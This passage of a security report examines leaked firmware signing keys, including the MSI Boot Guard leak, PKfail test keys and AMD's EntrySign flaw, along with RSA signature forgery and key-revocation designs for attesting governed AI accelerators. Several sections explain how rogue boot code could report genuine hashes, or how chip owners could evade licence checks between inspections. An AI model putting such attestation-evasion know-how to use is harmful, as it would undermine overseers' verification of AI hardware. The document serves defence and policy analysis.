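On 5 May 2023 Matrosov announced on Twitter that an "Intel OEM private key" had leaked, "causing an impact on the entire ecosystem." He said Boot Guard might not be effective on certain devices with Intel's 11th, 12th and 13th generation processors. Many readers took this to mean that Intel had lost one of its own keys. One of them, commenting on ServeTheHome's *Intel BootGuard OEM Private Key Allegedly Leaked* (2023), asked why MSI had access to Intel's private keys.

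Intel replied three days later. It said it was investigating, that system manufacturers generate the OEM keys for Boot Guard, and that "these are not Intel signing keys."

Intel was right about the most important point, that nothing in Binarly's lists would let anyone sign a startup module or a microcode update. A laptop from another company with the same 12th-generation processor as an MSI laptop will reject anything signed with MSI's key if its fuses hold a different hash, so an owner can learn very little from the processor generation about whether a computer is affected.

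Intel's reply describes how OEMs are supposed to get their keys, but the practice seems to have been looser. The debug key appeared on the products of at least five companies, which is unlikely if each had generated its own. In the 2022 case, Binarly found Intel and Supermicro devices with the same Boot Guard key and suspected that Intel might be creating keys for OEMs. Binarly's *PKfail* (2024), a report on a separate problem with test keys, says that several vendors had used, in production, leaked Boot Guard keys "distributed by Intel in their reference code." Reference code is sample firmware that Intel gives computer makers as a starting point. If that is correct, Intel can't treat the problem as one for the OEMs alone.

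Binarly's phrase "the entire ecosystem" goes well beyond its own numbers for the MSI files, though it was right that leaked keys can affect more than one company's products. Its 2025 report links the four Boot Guard keys only to MSI products and the debug key to 14 devices. Binarly's 2023 post also named Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro as affected, but the 2025 report lists them under the 2022 leak, which suggests that the earlier post confused the two incidents. Supermicro said on 9 May 2023 that, based on its review so far, its products were not affected.

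Commercial interests may have influenced both accounts. Binarly sells software that scans firmware for problems like this one, and Intel sells Boot Guard as a security feature.

### What an attacker still needs

A signed file does no harm until someone gets it onto a computer. Boot Guard checks the Initial Boot Block before it runs but doesn't prevent anyone from writing to it (Intel, 2024). Other protections control writing to the flash chip. For example, on computers that use Intel's BIOS Guard, flash updates can only go through BIOS Guard's own module.

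An attacker therefore needs either physical access to the motherboard or a way past its write protection. Binarly named the same two routes when Boot Guard keys leaked from the laptop maker Clevo. Its advisory, *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* (2025), rates the severity of the Clevo leak at 7.6 out of 10, assuming the attacker has physical access.

Kaspersky describes a software attack on MSI computers that would require administrator rights and running firmware-update programs that a company's IT staff could notice or block. The 27 image keys may make this easier, since an attacker could use one to sign an update that looks like MSI's own. On a product covered by both kinds of key, the attacker could use the image key to get the file into the flash chip and the Boot Guard key to get it past the check at the next startup.

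Experts disagreed about how worrying this was. Bud Broomhead, head of the security company Viakoo, told Dark Reading that the overall threat to MSI devices was "relatively low" because of the number of steps involved. John Bambenek, of the security firm Netenrich, expected incidents to continue for years, as he said they usually do after signing keys are stolen. Both can be right about ordinary customers, whose attackers are strangers. A computer's owner who wants to deceive a verifier faces few of the same obstacles, because the owner has the administrator password and the motherboard.

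Binarly also checked the firmware on MSI's website for suspicious differences from earlier versions and concluded that nobody had implanted malicious code. This is good evidence that people who downloaded firmware from MSI were safe, but it doesn't rule out rogue firmware that somebody signed later and installed directly on a particular computer.

Owners can at least check whether their computer trusts a leaked key. The Linux firmware updater fwupd compares the computer's Boot Guard key with a list of known leaks and displays a warning if it finds a match, according to its documentation, *Plugin: Intel MKHI*. Matrosov and Pagani were still finding leaked Boot Guard keys in firmware released in 2025.

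### What happens to a PC's attestations

None of the keys that Binarly listed was an attestation root, whether Intel's or AMD's. MSI would have had no reason to hold one.

Attestation on PCs usually relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component with its own keys. Eclypsium's *The Keys to the Kingdom and the Intel Boot Process* explains that the TPM's manufacturer certifies its identity key, so that key too is separate from the OEM's Boot Guard keys. During start-up, code on the computer sends the TPM a hash of each piece of firmware before running it. The TPM chains these hashes together in a register, much as AMD's security processor does with the pages of a virtual machine, so later code can add to the register but cannot set it back to an earlier value. The TPM signs the register's contents when a verifier requests them. It does not read the firmware itself, so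 it cannot check whether the hashes it received were correct.

The leak's effect on these reports depends on which code sends the first hash. Intel (2024), in a white paper on hardening the startup module, describes Boot Guard as a "static root of trust for measurement", meaning that besides Boot Guard's signature checks, the startup module can hash the Initial Boot Block for the TPM. The OEM sets checking and measuring separately when it programs the fuses.

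If an attacker uses MSI's main key to install a rogue boot block on a computer with measurement turned on, Intel's startup module accepts the signatures but also records the rogue block's real hash before the block runs. A verifier that knows the hash of MSI's genuine block will detect the difference. It can't rely on the later measurements, because the rogue block measures whatever runs next and can report the expected hashes instead of the real ones.

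If the OEM has turned on only the signature check, the boot block takes the first measurement itself. A rogue block can then send the TPM the hash of the genuine block, followed by the genuine hashes of everything after it. The TPM signs a report identical to one from an untampered computer, using a key that never leaked. The leak defeated the signature check on the 116 products Binarly counted, but that count does not show how many would also pass a remote check this way.

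Intel and the OEM each sign part of a PC's early firmware. The thieves got only the OEM's keys, which gave MSI's customers some protection. Nvidia signs all of the firmware involved in its GPUs, so they have no such division. In either design, a boot measurement is only as trustworthy as the first code that takes it. In an MSI computer, that code was either Intel's startup module, whose signing key was not among the stolen files, or a boot block that anyone with MSI's key could replace.

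## How else have signing keys escaped?

The group that took MSI's keys broke into the company, but most of the other keys in the public record got out, or became a risk, without a break-in. Companies have published private keys with their source code, included them in customer downloads, and sold products that trust keys meant only for testing. AMD protected its processors' microcode with a key that had already appeared in print as an example.

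| Case | What went wrong | Keys | Products | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo/LCFC, October 2022 | Someone posted the source code online | 5 Boot Guard keys and 1 sensor-hub key | 47, from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel | Binarly matched the keys to products |
| Clevo, 2025 | The company left the keys in an update package | 2 Boot Guard keys | 15 Gigabyte firmware images | Thierry Laurion reported it, Binarly confirmed it |
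| Dasharo, October to December 2025 | The developer released the wrong file | 1 temporary key, since deleted | Two NovaCustom laptop models | The developer |
| PKfail, 2024 | Makers shipped a test key | A Secure Boot master key | About 10% of the firmware examined | Binarly |
| Supermicro, 2024 | The maker shipped a test key | 1 server-management key, not known to have leaked | 28 server boards | Binarly |
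| Nvidia, February 2022 | Theft | 2 certificates for Windows software | Windows computers | The thieves published them |
| AMD EntrySign, 2024 | The secret was never secret | 1 key shared by every chip | Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors | Google |

### Keys that companies published themselves

In October 2022 a GitHub user named LCFCASD created a public repository called ICE_TEA_BIOS, which held six gigabytes of firmware material for computers with Intel's Alder Lake processors. The user name resembles the name of LCFC, a company that builds laptops for Lenovo. Matrosov and Pagani say the motive is still unclear, and that the upload could have been an honest mistake or an attack.

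The repository combined Intel's reference firmware, the firmware that Insyde supplies to computer makers, and Lenovo's own version. Firmware passes from Intel to Insyde to Lenovo, and a private key stored beside the code goes to everyone who needs the code. This may be how one repository came to hold keys that worked on products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel.

Clevo makes laptops and firmware that other brands sell under their own names. Two of its private keys leaked in an update package meant for wide distribution, so anyone who had saved the package had the keys. Matrosov and Pagani found them inside an executable in the package and again, unencrypted, in some of the other files.

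The response was slow. The CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University, notified Gigabyte in March 2025 and Clevo in June. It published its note, *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025), in October. By then Clevo had reportedly withdrawn the package but had announced no steps for owners to take. The note listed 25 organisations, and the center could not say whether products from 18 of them, including Clevo and Gigabyte, were affected.

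The Dasharo case involved the same kind of publishing mistake, but no private key escaped. Dasharo is firmware that the Polish company 3mdeb develops for NovaCustom laptops, among others. According to 3mdeb's *Dasharo TrustRoot Ephemeral Key Incident*, NovaCustom alone holds the production key, and 3mdeb signs its development builds with temporary keys. A customer who wants Boot Guard can burn the hash of NovaCustom's key into the laptop's fuses at home with a tool from 3mdeb.

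In autumn 2025 a release engineer confused two files with similar names and published a development build for fusing laptops. Anyone who fused a V540TU or V560TU between 24 October and 5 December may have permanently set it to trust only a temporary key. 3mdeb had deleted the private half of that key, so nobody can sign another update for those laptops, and the only repair is a new mainboard. If 3mdeb had kept the private half on a server and somebody had copied it, the laptops would have been as exposed as MSI's.

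The fusing process could not have caught the mistake, because the fuses accept any hash and the development build was validly signed with the key it named. 3mdeb has since released a script that compares the key in a laptop's firmware with NovaCustom's real one. Running the same comparison before publication would have prevented the incident.

### Test keys in finished products

Suppliers give computer makers reference code that includes sample keys so that a first build will run. The makers are supposed to replace the keys before selling anything. Binarly's PKfail research is about makers that sold products with the sample keys still in place.

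A signing key for UEFI Secure Boot, a check that runs after Boot Guard, has also leaked. The motherboard's firmware uses Secure Boot to decide which operating-system loaders may run, and a master key called the Platform Key controls the list of approved loaders. In 2024 Binarly noticed that the Platform Key on some devices was named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK". AMI, or American Megatrends, writes firmware that many PC makers use. The private half of one of these test keys had leaked in 2023, among files associated with the hardware maker AAEON.

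Matrosov and Pagani put the share of affected firmware at around 10%. They say the problem went beyond AMI's customers, as shown by firmware that owners later submitted to Binarly's checking website. The key's name contained a warning, but makers reacted only when Binarly publicised the problem in July 2024. The number of affected devices then fell sharply.

The same research found that Lenovo used 154 different Platform Keys from 2021 to 2024, while Acer used 6. Six keys are easier to guard than 154, but if one of Acer's leaks, far more of its computers need an update.

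Supermicro's test key is a less clear-cut case. It belongs to the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on a server's motherboard that lets administrators control the machine remotely. In September 2024, Binarly's *Repeatable Failures* described a certificate labelled "RD1 BMC Test Key - DO NOT TRUST" in Supermicro's BMC firmware.

A Supermicro BMC starts in stages. Its read-only memory should check a small first bootloader, which checks a larger one, which checks the operating system and files. At each stage the firmware may try several public keys, and the check succeeds if any of them verifies the signature. Binarly ran the firmware in an emulator and confirmed that both bootloaders accept the test key. It also found images whose first bootloader was signed with the test key. Those images would probably start only if the chip's fuses also held the test key.

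Supermicro replied that its products were not affected because, on a production system, the BMC has to verify the whole image with the production key before it can use the test key on any single part. It also said that it strictly controls access to the test key and that the key is "still a secure key" despite its name.

Binarly agreed that the private key had not leaked and that nobody could exploit the problem at the time. But it had no evidence that the chip checks the whole image, which only the chip's read-only memory and fuses could confirm, and it noted that the default code for this controller checks just the first bootloader. Whether this is a real vulnerability depends on code in the chip that only Supermicro and its supplier can easily read. Binarly also doubted that the two keys were equally well protected. The production key seemed to come from a hardware security module and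 was valid for 15 years, while the test key was valid for almost 50. When Matrosov and Pagani looked again in 2025, the latest firmware for the affected boards still contained the test key.

Intel's products have a milder form of the problem. Some computers released between 2019 and December 2024 contain a module that checks highly privileged firmware, and the module's certificate comes from a "debug" issuer instead of the production one. The certificate, which holds the module's reference measurement, had expired in more than 67% of the 21,610 firmware images that Binarly scanned. Matrosov and Pagani found the debug module equivalent in function to its release version and concluded that neither the debug issuer nor the expiry was a security problem. But a verifier that required valid production certificates would have rejected most of these computers.

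### The theft from Nvidia

In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus\$ stole internal data from Nvidia and published part of it. The files included two certificates, with their private keys, that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and other attackers soon used the keys to sign malware.

A GPU's boot code does not check Windows certificates, so these keys could not be used to make rogue GPU firmware or forge an attestation. The theft still matters for governed chips because only Nvidia signs its GPUs' firmware, and the thieves were inside its network.

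### A key from a public standard

Microcode is the code inside a processor that controls how it carries out some of its instructions. AMD fixes faults by issuing signed microcode updates, and the processor verifies the signature before loading one. In September 2024 a team at Google told AMD it had found a way around this check. The flaw, known as EntrySign, affects processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5, according to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026).

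The fault was in how the processor hashed the update; AMD's private key did not leak. AMD had used CMAC, a message authentication code, which turns a secret key and a message into a short tag. Two parties who share the key can use the tag to detect tampering by outsiders, but CMAC is not meant to stop someone who knows the key. A proper hash function has no key. Every processor had to contain the same CMAC key, because they all have to get the same result for the same update.

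*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that such a key could not have stayed secret for ever, because extracting it from a single chip would expose all the others. The key that Google's researchers extracted from one old Zen 1 processor was the worked example in a publication by NIST, the American standards agency, and AMD had kept using it until at least Zen 4. With it, the researchers could make altered microcode pass as AMD's.

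Matrosov and Pagani blame the example key for the flaw, while Google blames the choice of function. Google's diagnosis is more useful because a random key would have made the attack harder to find but still left every chip dependent on one shared secret.

An attacker needs administrator rights on the machine to load microcode, which is a serious obstacle on an ordinary server. In confidential computing, however, the suspected attacker is the cloud operator, who already has those rights. Malicious microcode can change what the processor's instructions do while it runs an encrypted virtual machine, and the hash of the virtual machine's starting contents will still be correct. Google held back the full details until 5 March 2025, a month after the first public notice, to give users time to "re-establish trust on their confidential-compute workloads."

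AMD replaced CMAC with a secure hash function. It also updated the firmware of its security processor, so that the new check is in place before the main cores can try to load tampered microcode. Customers get this fix from their computer's maker, in a motherboard firmware update. A machine without that update can't verify the new signature format, and Ubuntu says the operating system will then fall back to the last compatible microcode, released in October 2025. Ubuntu adds that a companion update keeps attestation secure on machines with the necessary firmware. A verifier therefore has to know which versions predate the fix and reject reports that show them.

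The flaw was also hard to keep secret until the fix was ready. In January 2025, before AMD and Google had announced anything, ASUS mentioned the fix on a download page for one of its motherboards, then removed the mention within about a day.

### Forging a signature without the key

An attacker might also get a valid signature by calculation. RSA, the signature scheme behind many firmware keys, uses a public number $N$, the product of two secret primes, and a pair of exponents, a public $e$ and a private $d$. The signature on a message $m$ is $s = m^d \bmod N$, and anyone can check that $s^e \bmod N = m$. Signatures made this way can be combined, because

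$$(m_1 m_2)^d = m_1^d \, m_2^d \pmod N$$

so multiplying the signatures on two messages gives a valid signature on their product. To prevent this, signing standards put the message's hash into a block with a fixed pattern, called padding. The product of two padded blocks will almost never have the right pattern.

In September 2026 researchers used a more elaborate version of this idea to forge a 1,024-bit RSA signature. The work took five months and 1,380 core-years, the equivalent of one processor core running for 1,380 years. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier pointed out on his security blog (*Entries Tagged "RSA"*) that the method dates from 2007, does not recover the private key, and works only on signatures without padding, which is not how people generally use RSA.

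Two months later Google DeepMind, with cryptographers from the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria, repeated the forgery with less computing. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that two AI agents did it with 391 core-years in 3.2 days, on up to 300,000 cores. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and ran 336 experiments without anyone debugging by hand. Most of the gain came from better code and organisation, not from a new way to attack RSA. The September group had used a real hardware security module, while DeepMind used a software imitation and a test problem it knew in advance.

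The attacker must first get the signing machine to process about four billion chosen inputs, and can then choose what to forge. This matters for firmware because companies rely on hardware security modules to limit the harm an intruder can do, since someone who loses access to the module should also lose the ability to sign. With this attack, an intruder could save the four billion outputs, which at 128 bytes each would fit on a one-terabyte disk, and later forge a signature on a file that did not exist at the time of the break-in.

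Collecting the answers would be conspicuous, though, because it would take 46 days at 1,000 signatures a second on a machine that may normally sign a few files a week. The attack doesn't work on a module that computes the hash itself instead of accepting one from the caller.

WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) explains that padding gives no extra protection once the attacker controls about half or more of the signed block. Antipov gives the threshold as 65 of the 128 bytes. Firmware signatures often cover a 32-byte hash, and these remain harder to forge. DeepMind estimates that its new method for that case is about 1,600 times better than the previous one, but it has not run it at realistic key sizes.

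The other route is to factor $N$ into its two primes, which reveals the private key. The largest number of this kind publicly factored by September 2026 was the 896-bit RSA-896, which an Anthropic researcher factored that month using Claude and idle GPUs (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Factoring the 1,024-bit key in DeepMind's test would still take between 500,000 and a million core-years. A second DeepMind paper proposes one large preparatory calculation, requiring about as much computation as breaking a single key, after which each further 1,024-bit key would take about a thirtieth of the computation that earlier bulk methods need. Nobody has implemented this yet, but it would suit an attacker who wanted to break many old firmware keys at once.

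NIST's guidance no longer allows new signatures with 1,024-bit keys but still allows old ones to be checked. A chip whose boot code trusts such a key cannot distinguish an old signature from one that an attacker computed this year. AMD's root keys and Supermicro's test key are 4,096 bits long, and *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure. However, the September technique lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses, according to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026).

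By early December the US National Security Agency was urging government agencies and businesses to move to stronger encryption immediately. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the warning followed private disclosures by AI companies of unknown weaknesses in current systems, and that government agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. A chipmaker can follow that advice in its next design, but it can't change the first signature check in chips it has already sold, because that check is in read-only memory.

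### Has an attestation root ever escaped?

None of these incidents exposed a chipmaker's attestation root. The closest known risk was that AMD used one private key to sign both firmware and certificates for its Naples processors. The keys that researchers have extracted from AMD chips were device keys.

That is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The cases above became public because thieves published what they had taken or researchers found keys in firmware that anyone can download. There is no reason to include an attestation root in a firmware download, and a spy who stole one would not publish it. A company that discovered such a theft might not fully disclose it, as MSI's silence about its keys suggests.

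### Which leaks would a split key have stopped?

A company can split a signing key among several holders so that none has the whole key and a minimum number must cooperate to sign. Splitting would have prevented the Lenovo/LCFC and Clevo leaks, and probably MSI's, because in each case complete private keys were in files that one person could copy. But the holders would have to keep their shares on separate systems. If all the shares had been on MSI's build servers, Money Message would have taken them all.

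Test keys are harder to deal with. A maker could split its production key perfectly and still sell a computer that trusts AMI's test key, because the computer accepts a signature from either key, however carefully each was guarded. Adding keys can also weaken security. Supermicro's bootloaders accept a signature from any one of several keys, so every additional key gives an attacker another target. Requiring several signatures helps only if the chip itself requires all of them, or a fixed number, and if none of the keys is left over from development.

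At Dasharo, 3mdeb and NovaCustom had divided the work so that the developer never held the production key. The wrong file went out anyway, because publishing it didn't require NovaCustom's signature. If both companies had been required to approve the released file, someone at NovaCustom would have had a chance to notice the wrong key.

Splitting the signing key among several holders would help against the first step of the RSA forgery, because the attacker would need enough of them to answer four billion requests. It would not help against factoring, which needs only the public key. It would not have prevented EntrySign either, because the fault was in the code that checked the signature, so AMD's processors would still have loaded Google's altered microcode.

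## Can a leaked key be withdrawn from chips already sold?

After a private key leaks, a company can only make every chip and verifier stop accepting the matching public key, because whoever took the private key has a copy. The difficulty depends on what has to change.

| What makes the key trusted | Example | What it takes to withdraw the key |
|---|---|---|
| One key hash in fuses | Intel's Boot Guard | New hardware |
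| A fused list of keys with revocation bits | Caliptra | Firmware signed with a spare key, then a burned fuse in every chip |
| Settings in rewritable storage | The Platform Key in UEFI Secure Boot | A firmware update for every computer |
| The verifier's own records | AMD's root certificate | A change at the verifier, once the news arrives |

### A single hash in fuses

Burning a fuse bit permanently changes it from 0 to 1. About 192 of the 384 bits in a SHA-384 hash are 1s. To write a new key's hash over the old one in the fuses, a company would need a key whose hash also has a 1 in all those places. The chance that a random key qualifies is about 1 in $2^{192}$, so no search will find such a key. In October 2025 Matrosov and Pagani told a conference of firmware developers that the Boot Guard hash "cannot be changed".

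A maker whose main Boot Guard key has leaked therefore has to keep using it. If MSI signed its next security update with a new key, its affected computers would reject the update. The CERT Coordination Center could only suggest that owners of Clevo-based computers find out whether they were exposed, watch for unauthorised firmware changes, and install updates from trusted sources, none of which withdraws the key.

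Matrosov and Pagani sorted Binarly's collection of firmware by release date and checked which images relied on leaked Boot Guard keys. The share spiked around 2023 because of the Lenovo/LCFC and MSI leaks. Two years later companies were still releasing such firmware, even without counting the keys that leaked from Clevo in 2025. The problem is probably larger than these figures suggest, because they leave out products that no longer get new firmware but still accept a leaked key.

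Makers removed the test keys in the PKfail case much faster, because the Platform Key is in rewritable storage. One of AMI's test keys appeared in firmware for 483 products between January 2015 and March 2024. The share of affected devices rose until Binarly publicised the problem in July 2024, and by October 2025 Matrosov and Pagani had found almost no affected firmware from that year. This is good evidence that publicity changes what companies release, but it doesn't show how many owners have updated the computers they already had.

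AMD's fix for its microcode check shows how long an update can take even when one is possible. In April 2026, 19 months after Google reported the flaw, Ubuntu was still explaining to administrators how to get the fix from their board makers. Some makers distribute it through a shared Linux service, but customers of others must download and install it themselves. Ubuntu 26.04 included the necessary operating-system changes, but Ubuntu was still working on them for earlier releases. On an older system, loading the new microcode could return the processor to the outdated version in the motherboard's firmware.

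Linux developers also added a list of hashes of genuine AMD microcode, so that the system loads only files that match. The list protects an honest administrator from a forged update, but it doesn't stop a cloud operator from deliberately loading one, since the operator can run Linux without the list.

### Spare keys

A chip can avoid Boot Guard's problem if it trusts several keys from the start and the manufacturer keeps some in reserve. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops data-centre standards, asks for a way to revoke firmware that a company has already signed. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification describes how this can work in an open-source root of trust.

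Each Caliptra firmware file carries a list of public-key hashes. The list has four entries for ECDSA, a conventional signature scheme, and either four for ML-DSA or 32 for LMS, two schemes meant to resist quantum computers. The chip's fuses hold only a hash of the whole list. When the chip starts, its boot code does the following:

1. It hashes the list in the file and compares the result with the fuses.
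2. It reads which keys signed the file and checks them against their places on the list.
3. It checks the revocation fuses, one for each key, and stops if either key's fuse has burned.
4. It verifies the manufacturer's ECDSA signature and its ML-DSA or LMS signature, and then the chip owner's signatures.
5. It compares the firmware's version number with a counter in the fuses.

If the first ECDSA key leaks, the manufacturer can sign its next release with the second and burn the first key's revocation fuse. It can do this three times and still have a key left. It can't add a fifth key, because a longer list would have a different hash.

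Some of the 32 LMS entries may not be usable. Fuse memory usually stores check bits that correct reading errors, but these no longer match the data if someone burns more bits later. Designers therefore store several copies of each revocation bit. According to CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses*, this leaves 16 or fewer usable LMS bits unless the hardware provides the copies. A larger version of the design, Caliptra Subsystem, has a 16-bit field that marks which fused list hashes are valid. Each list has its own revocation bits, so a manufacturer that fuses a second list has a second set of keys in reserve.

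Other chips allow different numbers of key changes. Nvidia's *PKC Key Revocation* covers Jetson, its small computers for robots and other devices, whose keys belong to the company that builds the product. AMD's *Key Revocation* (2020) covers its Versal programmable chips, and OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* covers an open-source security chip.

| Chip | Main signing keys | Keys it can lose and still start |
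|---|---|---|
| Caliptra | 4 ECDSA, plus 4 ML-DSA or 32 LMS | 3 ECDSA |
| OpenTitan Earl Grey | 4 ECDSA and 4 SLH-DSA | 3 of each |
| Jetson Thor | 16 | 15 |
| Jetson Orin | 3 | 2 |
| AMD Versal | 3 | 2 |

Versal also has 256 places for revoking secondary keys, so a company can keep its main keys locked away and use secondary ones for everyday signing. Nobody can revoke the last main key on Nvidia's Jetson, so the device always has a key that works, but there is no remedy if that key leaks. AMD lets a company revoke Versal's third and last main key, but the device then never starts again.

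None of this shows what an AI accelerator in a data centre can do. Nvidia's white paper on its H100 and Blackwell GPUs describes secure boot only in outline, so a buyer can't tell how many firmware keys those chips accept or whether Nvidia can revoke one. Caliptra is also too recent to be in many chips already in use, since its first version dates from March 2024 (CHIPS Alliance, 2025).

Spare keys help only if the thief doesn't get them too. Money Message took four Boot Guard keys from MSI in one break-in. CHIPS Alliance recommends generating the LMS keys in several hardware security modules in different places.

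### Who can order a revocation?

The chip burns the fuse on command, and an attacker may be able to send that command. An attacker who revoked every key would permanently disable the chip. CHIPS Alliance therefore requires chips to check who sent the command, but lets the company that builds the chip choose the method. Its *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification* suggests accepting commands only from a trusted part of the chip, or checking a signature or a shared secret.

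A stolen firmware-signing key is most dangerous if it can also authorise revocations. On NXP's i.MX chips, for example, software can write to the revocation fuses only if the signer of the boot image has allowed it, according to Foundries.io's *Revoke Secure Boot keys on i.MX*. On a chip with no other safeguard, a thief with one of four keys could revoke the other three. The chip would then accept only the stolen key, and the manufacturer could no longer update it.

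Jetson Thor has an optional rule that limits which keys a thief can revoke, because firmware signed with one key can revoke only lower-numbered keys. A thief with key 0 can't revoke any, while a thief with key 5 can revoke keys 0 to 4. The owner can then revoke key 5 with firmware signed by key 6.

### Old firmware and version numbers

Revoking a key blocks everything it signed, including good firmware. The chip can't accept only the files signed before the leak, because a thief can backdate a forgery. Every machine therefore needs firmware signed with a new key, including in its backup copies, before the fuse that revokes the old key is burned. Jetson Thor keeps two copies of its boot software and will not revoke a key that either copy still uses, so a company that updates its devices remotely has to send the update twice. A spare part that was in a warehouse during the revocation will still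 accept the leaked key when someone installs it.

A version counter may look like a simpler remedy. The chip stores a minimum version number in its fuses and accepts firmware only if

$$\text{the signature is valid and } v_{\text{firmware}} \geq v_{\text{fuses}}$$

This stops an attacker from reinstalling a genuine old release with a known flaw. It doesn't stop someone who has the signing key, because the signer chooses $v_{\text{firmware}}$. If the counter is at 7, the thief labels the rogue firmware 7, and if the manufacturer raises the counter to 8, the thief signs another copy labelled 8. The thief could also label it with the highest possible number, and if the rogue firmware can raise the counter to match, the chip will reject every later release from the manufacturer.

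The counter is still useful alongside revocation. Nvidia requires a similar protection on Jetson Orin because running earlier software would otherwise undermine key revocation.

### Offline chips and unwilling owners

A chip burns the fuse that revokes a key only when it receives a command, so a chip without a network connection keeps accepting the leaked key until someone updates it by hand. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* suggests storing several keys in such devices in advance, along with a table of revoked keys that only the boot code can change. The device then has a replacement key, but someone still has to send it the revocation.

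An owner who wants to escape a governed chip's licence check may also choose not to update it, so that it keeps accepting the leaked key. Firmware with an expiry date would put some pressure on owners to update, but not on those who have already installed rogue firmware.

The verifier may be able to act against a leaked key without the owner's help. According to the CHIPS Alliance boot-code specification, Caliptra's boot code records which of the manufacturer's keys signed the firmware and includes this in the chip's measurements. It does so before the firmware runs, so rogue firmware cannot hide which key signed it. From the day of the leak, a verifier could reject every report that involves the leaked key.

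However, the measurements don't include the revocation fuses. If the leaked key still worked, an owner could run the new release for an inspection and then return to rogue firmware. The manufacturer can prevent this by making the new release burn the fuse before doing anything else. The hash of that release in a report is then good evidence that the fuse has burned.

### Certificates and lists

A leaked attestation root or device key is easier to withdraw, because the verifier does the checking and can change its own records. For a device key, the manufacturer adds the certificate to a public revocation list. CHIPS Alliance also recommends, but doesn't require, that manufacturers run a service that lets verifiers check a certificate's status. A step like this is necessary because Caliptra's device certificates don't expire until 31 December 9999.

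Caliptra also lets the owner give a chip a new identity. The owner burns fresh random data into one of two spare fuse slots, and the chip derives a new key from that data and its factory secret. Someone who copied the factory secret before the sale can't compute the new key. But they could use the copied secret to vouch for a false key when the owner registers the new one, so the factory identity alone can't prove that a key came from the real chip. CHIPS Alliance therefore tells owners to register the chip in a way that a remote attacker can't intercept.

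If the attestation root leaks, a verifier can stop trusting it, but then no chip certified under it can prove it is genuine. The manufacturer would have to certify the same device keys again under a new root, using records from before the leak. AMD may be able to do this without touching the chips, since its service already creates certificates on request. A Caliptra chip's factory certificate cannot be renewed, but its owner may certify the chip's public key instead. A regulator could do the same for governed chips if it had recorded their public keys at sale.

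These remedies fail if the verifier's list is out of date. UEFI Secure Boot has a list of boot software that computers must refuse to run. In July 2024 Microsoft added entries that blocked a known way around Secure Boot. The copy of the list published by the UEFI Forum, the industry body behind the standard, lacked those entries. Matrosov and Pagani found that devices that relied on the Forum's copy were open to a publicly known attack for about six months.

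### A leak in a fleet of 100,000 chips

Suppose a cloud company runs 100,000 AI accelerators, and the chipmaker announces that its firmware-signing key has leaked. If each chip has four key slots, as in Caliptra, instead of one fused key hash, the thief has only the keys for the first slot.

| On the day of the leak | One fused hash | Four slots |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Publishes the hash of every genuine release; has to keep signing with the leaked key | Signs a new release with the second slot's keys, which burns the first slot's fuses; publishes its hash |
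| Operator | Restricts who can write firmware; compares each chip's firmware with the published hashes | Does the same, then installs the new release and restarts every chip |
| Verifier | Accepts only the published hashes, and only if boot code in read-only memory measured the firmware | Does the same, and sets a date after which it rejects firmware signed with the first slot's keys |

The second fleet can recover, but the operator has to restart every chip completely. Caliptra can install some updates without a restart, but not one signed with a different key. If the operator can take 5,000 chips out of service each day, this will take 20 days. A verifier that rejected the leaked key immediately would reject the whole fleet on the first day, while one that waited 20 days would have to rely on hashes in the meantime. If one chip in a thousand failed to restart, replacing the 100 failed chips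 would cost \$3 million at \$30,000 each.

Replacing the whole first fleet would cost \$3 billion. An honest operator might reasonably keep the chips, because an outsider would still have to find a way to install rogue firmware. Its customers could still rely on the hashes if boot code in read-only memory takes the first measurement. Otherwise, only new chips would restore attestation.

Even accurate hashes are not enough for a regulator, because they show only what a chip was running when it produced a report, and an owner could load firmware without the licence check between reports. In the first fleet, all 100,000 chips would accept such firmware for the rest of their working lives. In the second, an owner might hold back 2,000 chips, but the other 98,000 would report the new release. A regulator with a list of all the chips would know which ones were missing and could send inspectors.

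### When the chipmaker is the suspect

These remedies depend on the chipmaker wanting the leaked key withdrawn. Two rival states that rely on the same company's chips might worry about what the company itself will sign. Baker and colleagues' suggestion to revoke the designer's key and let the verifier approve firmware addresses this case.

Caliptra's revocation fuses are not enough for this, because all four ECDSA keys on the list belong to the manufacturer, and the chip would not start with all four revoked. The chip would need a second list containing the verifier's keys. The manufacturer would have to agree to this before selling the chip, since it controls what the factory fuses. The other state would also need proof that the fuses revoking the manufacturer's keys had burned. A report from the chip would not prove this, because the firmware that burns the fuses would carry the manufacturer's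 signature, and the measurements do not include the fuses.

Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems for checks built into AI chips. They call for thoroughly vetted, open-source designs for secure boot, which chipmakers would then have to adopt. Network taps and power sensors are more practical for chips already sold because they could be added afterward.

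## Can a government make a chipmaker sign rogue firmware?

A chipmaker that keeps its signing keys secure may still have to sign firmware because a government has ordered or pressured it to. Compelled signing of this kind leaves no stolen key to revoke, and a chip treats the firmware like any other release.

The public record contains no case of a government making a chipmaker sign firmware. The closest court case, over an iPhone in 2016, ended before any appeals court ruled. A government could apply pressure in at least four ways, and the chipmaker's chances of resisting or telling anyone depend on the method.

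| Route | What the company has to do | Closest public example |
|---|---|---|
| Order to write and sign code | Build the altered software and approve it | The FBI's 2016 court order to Apple |
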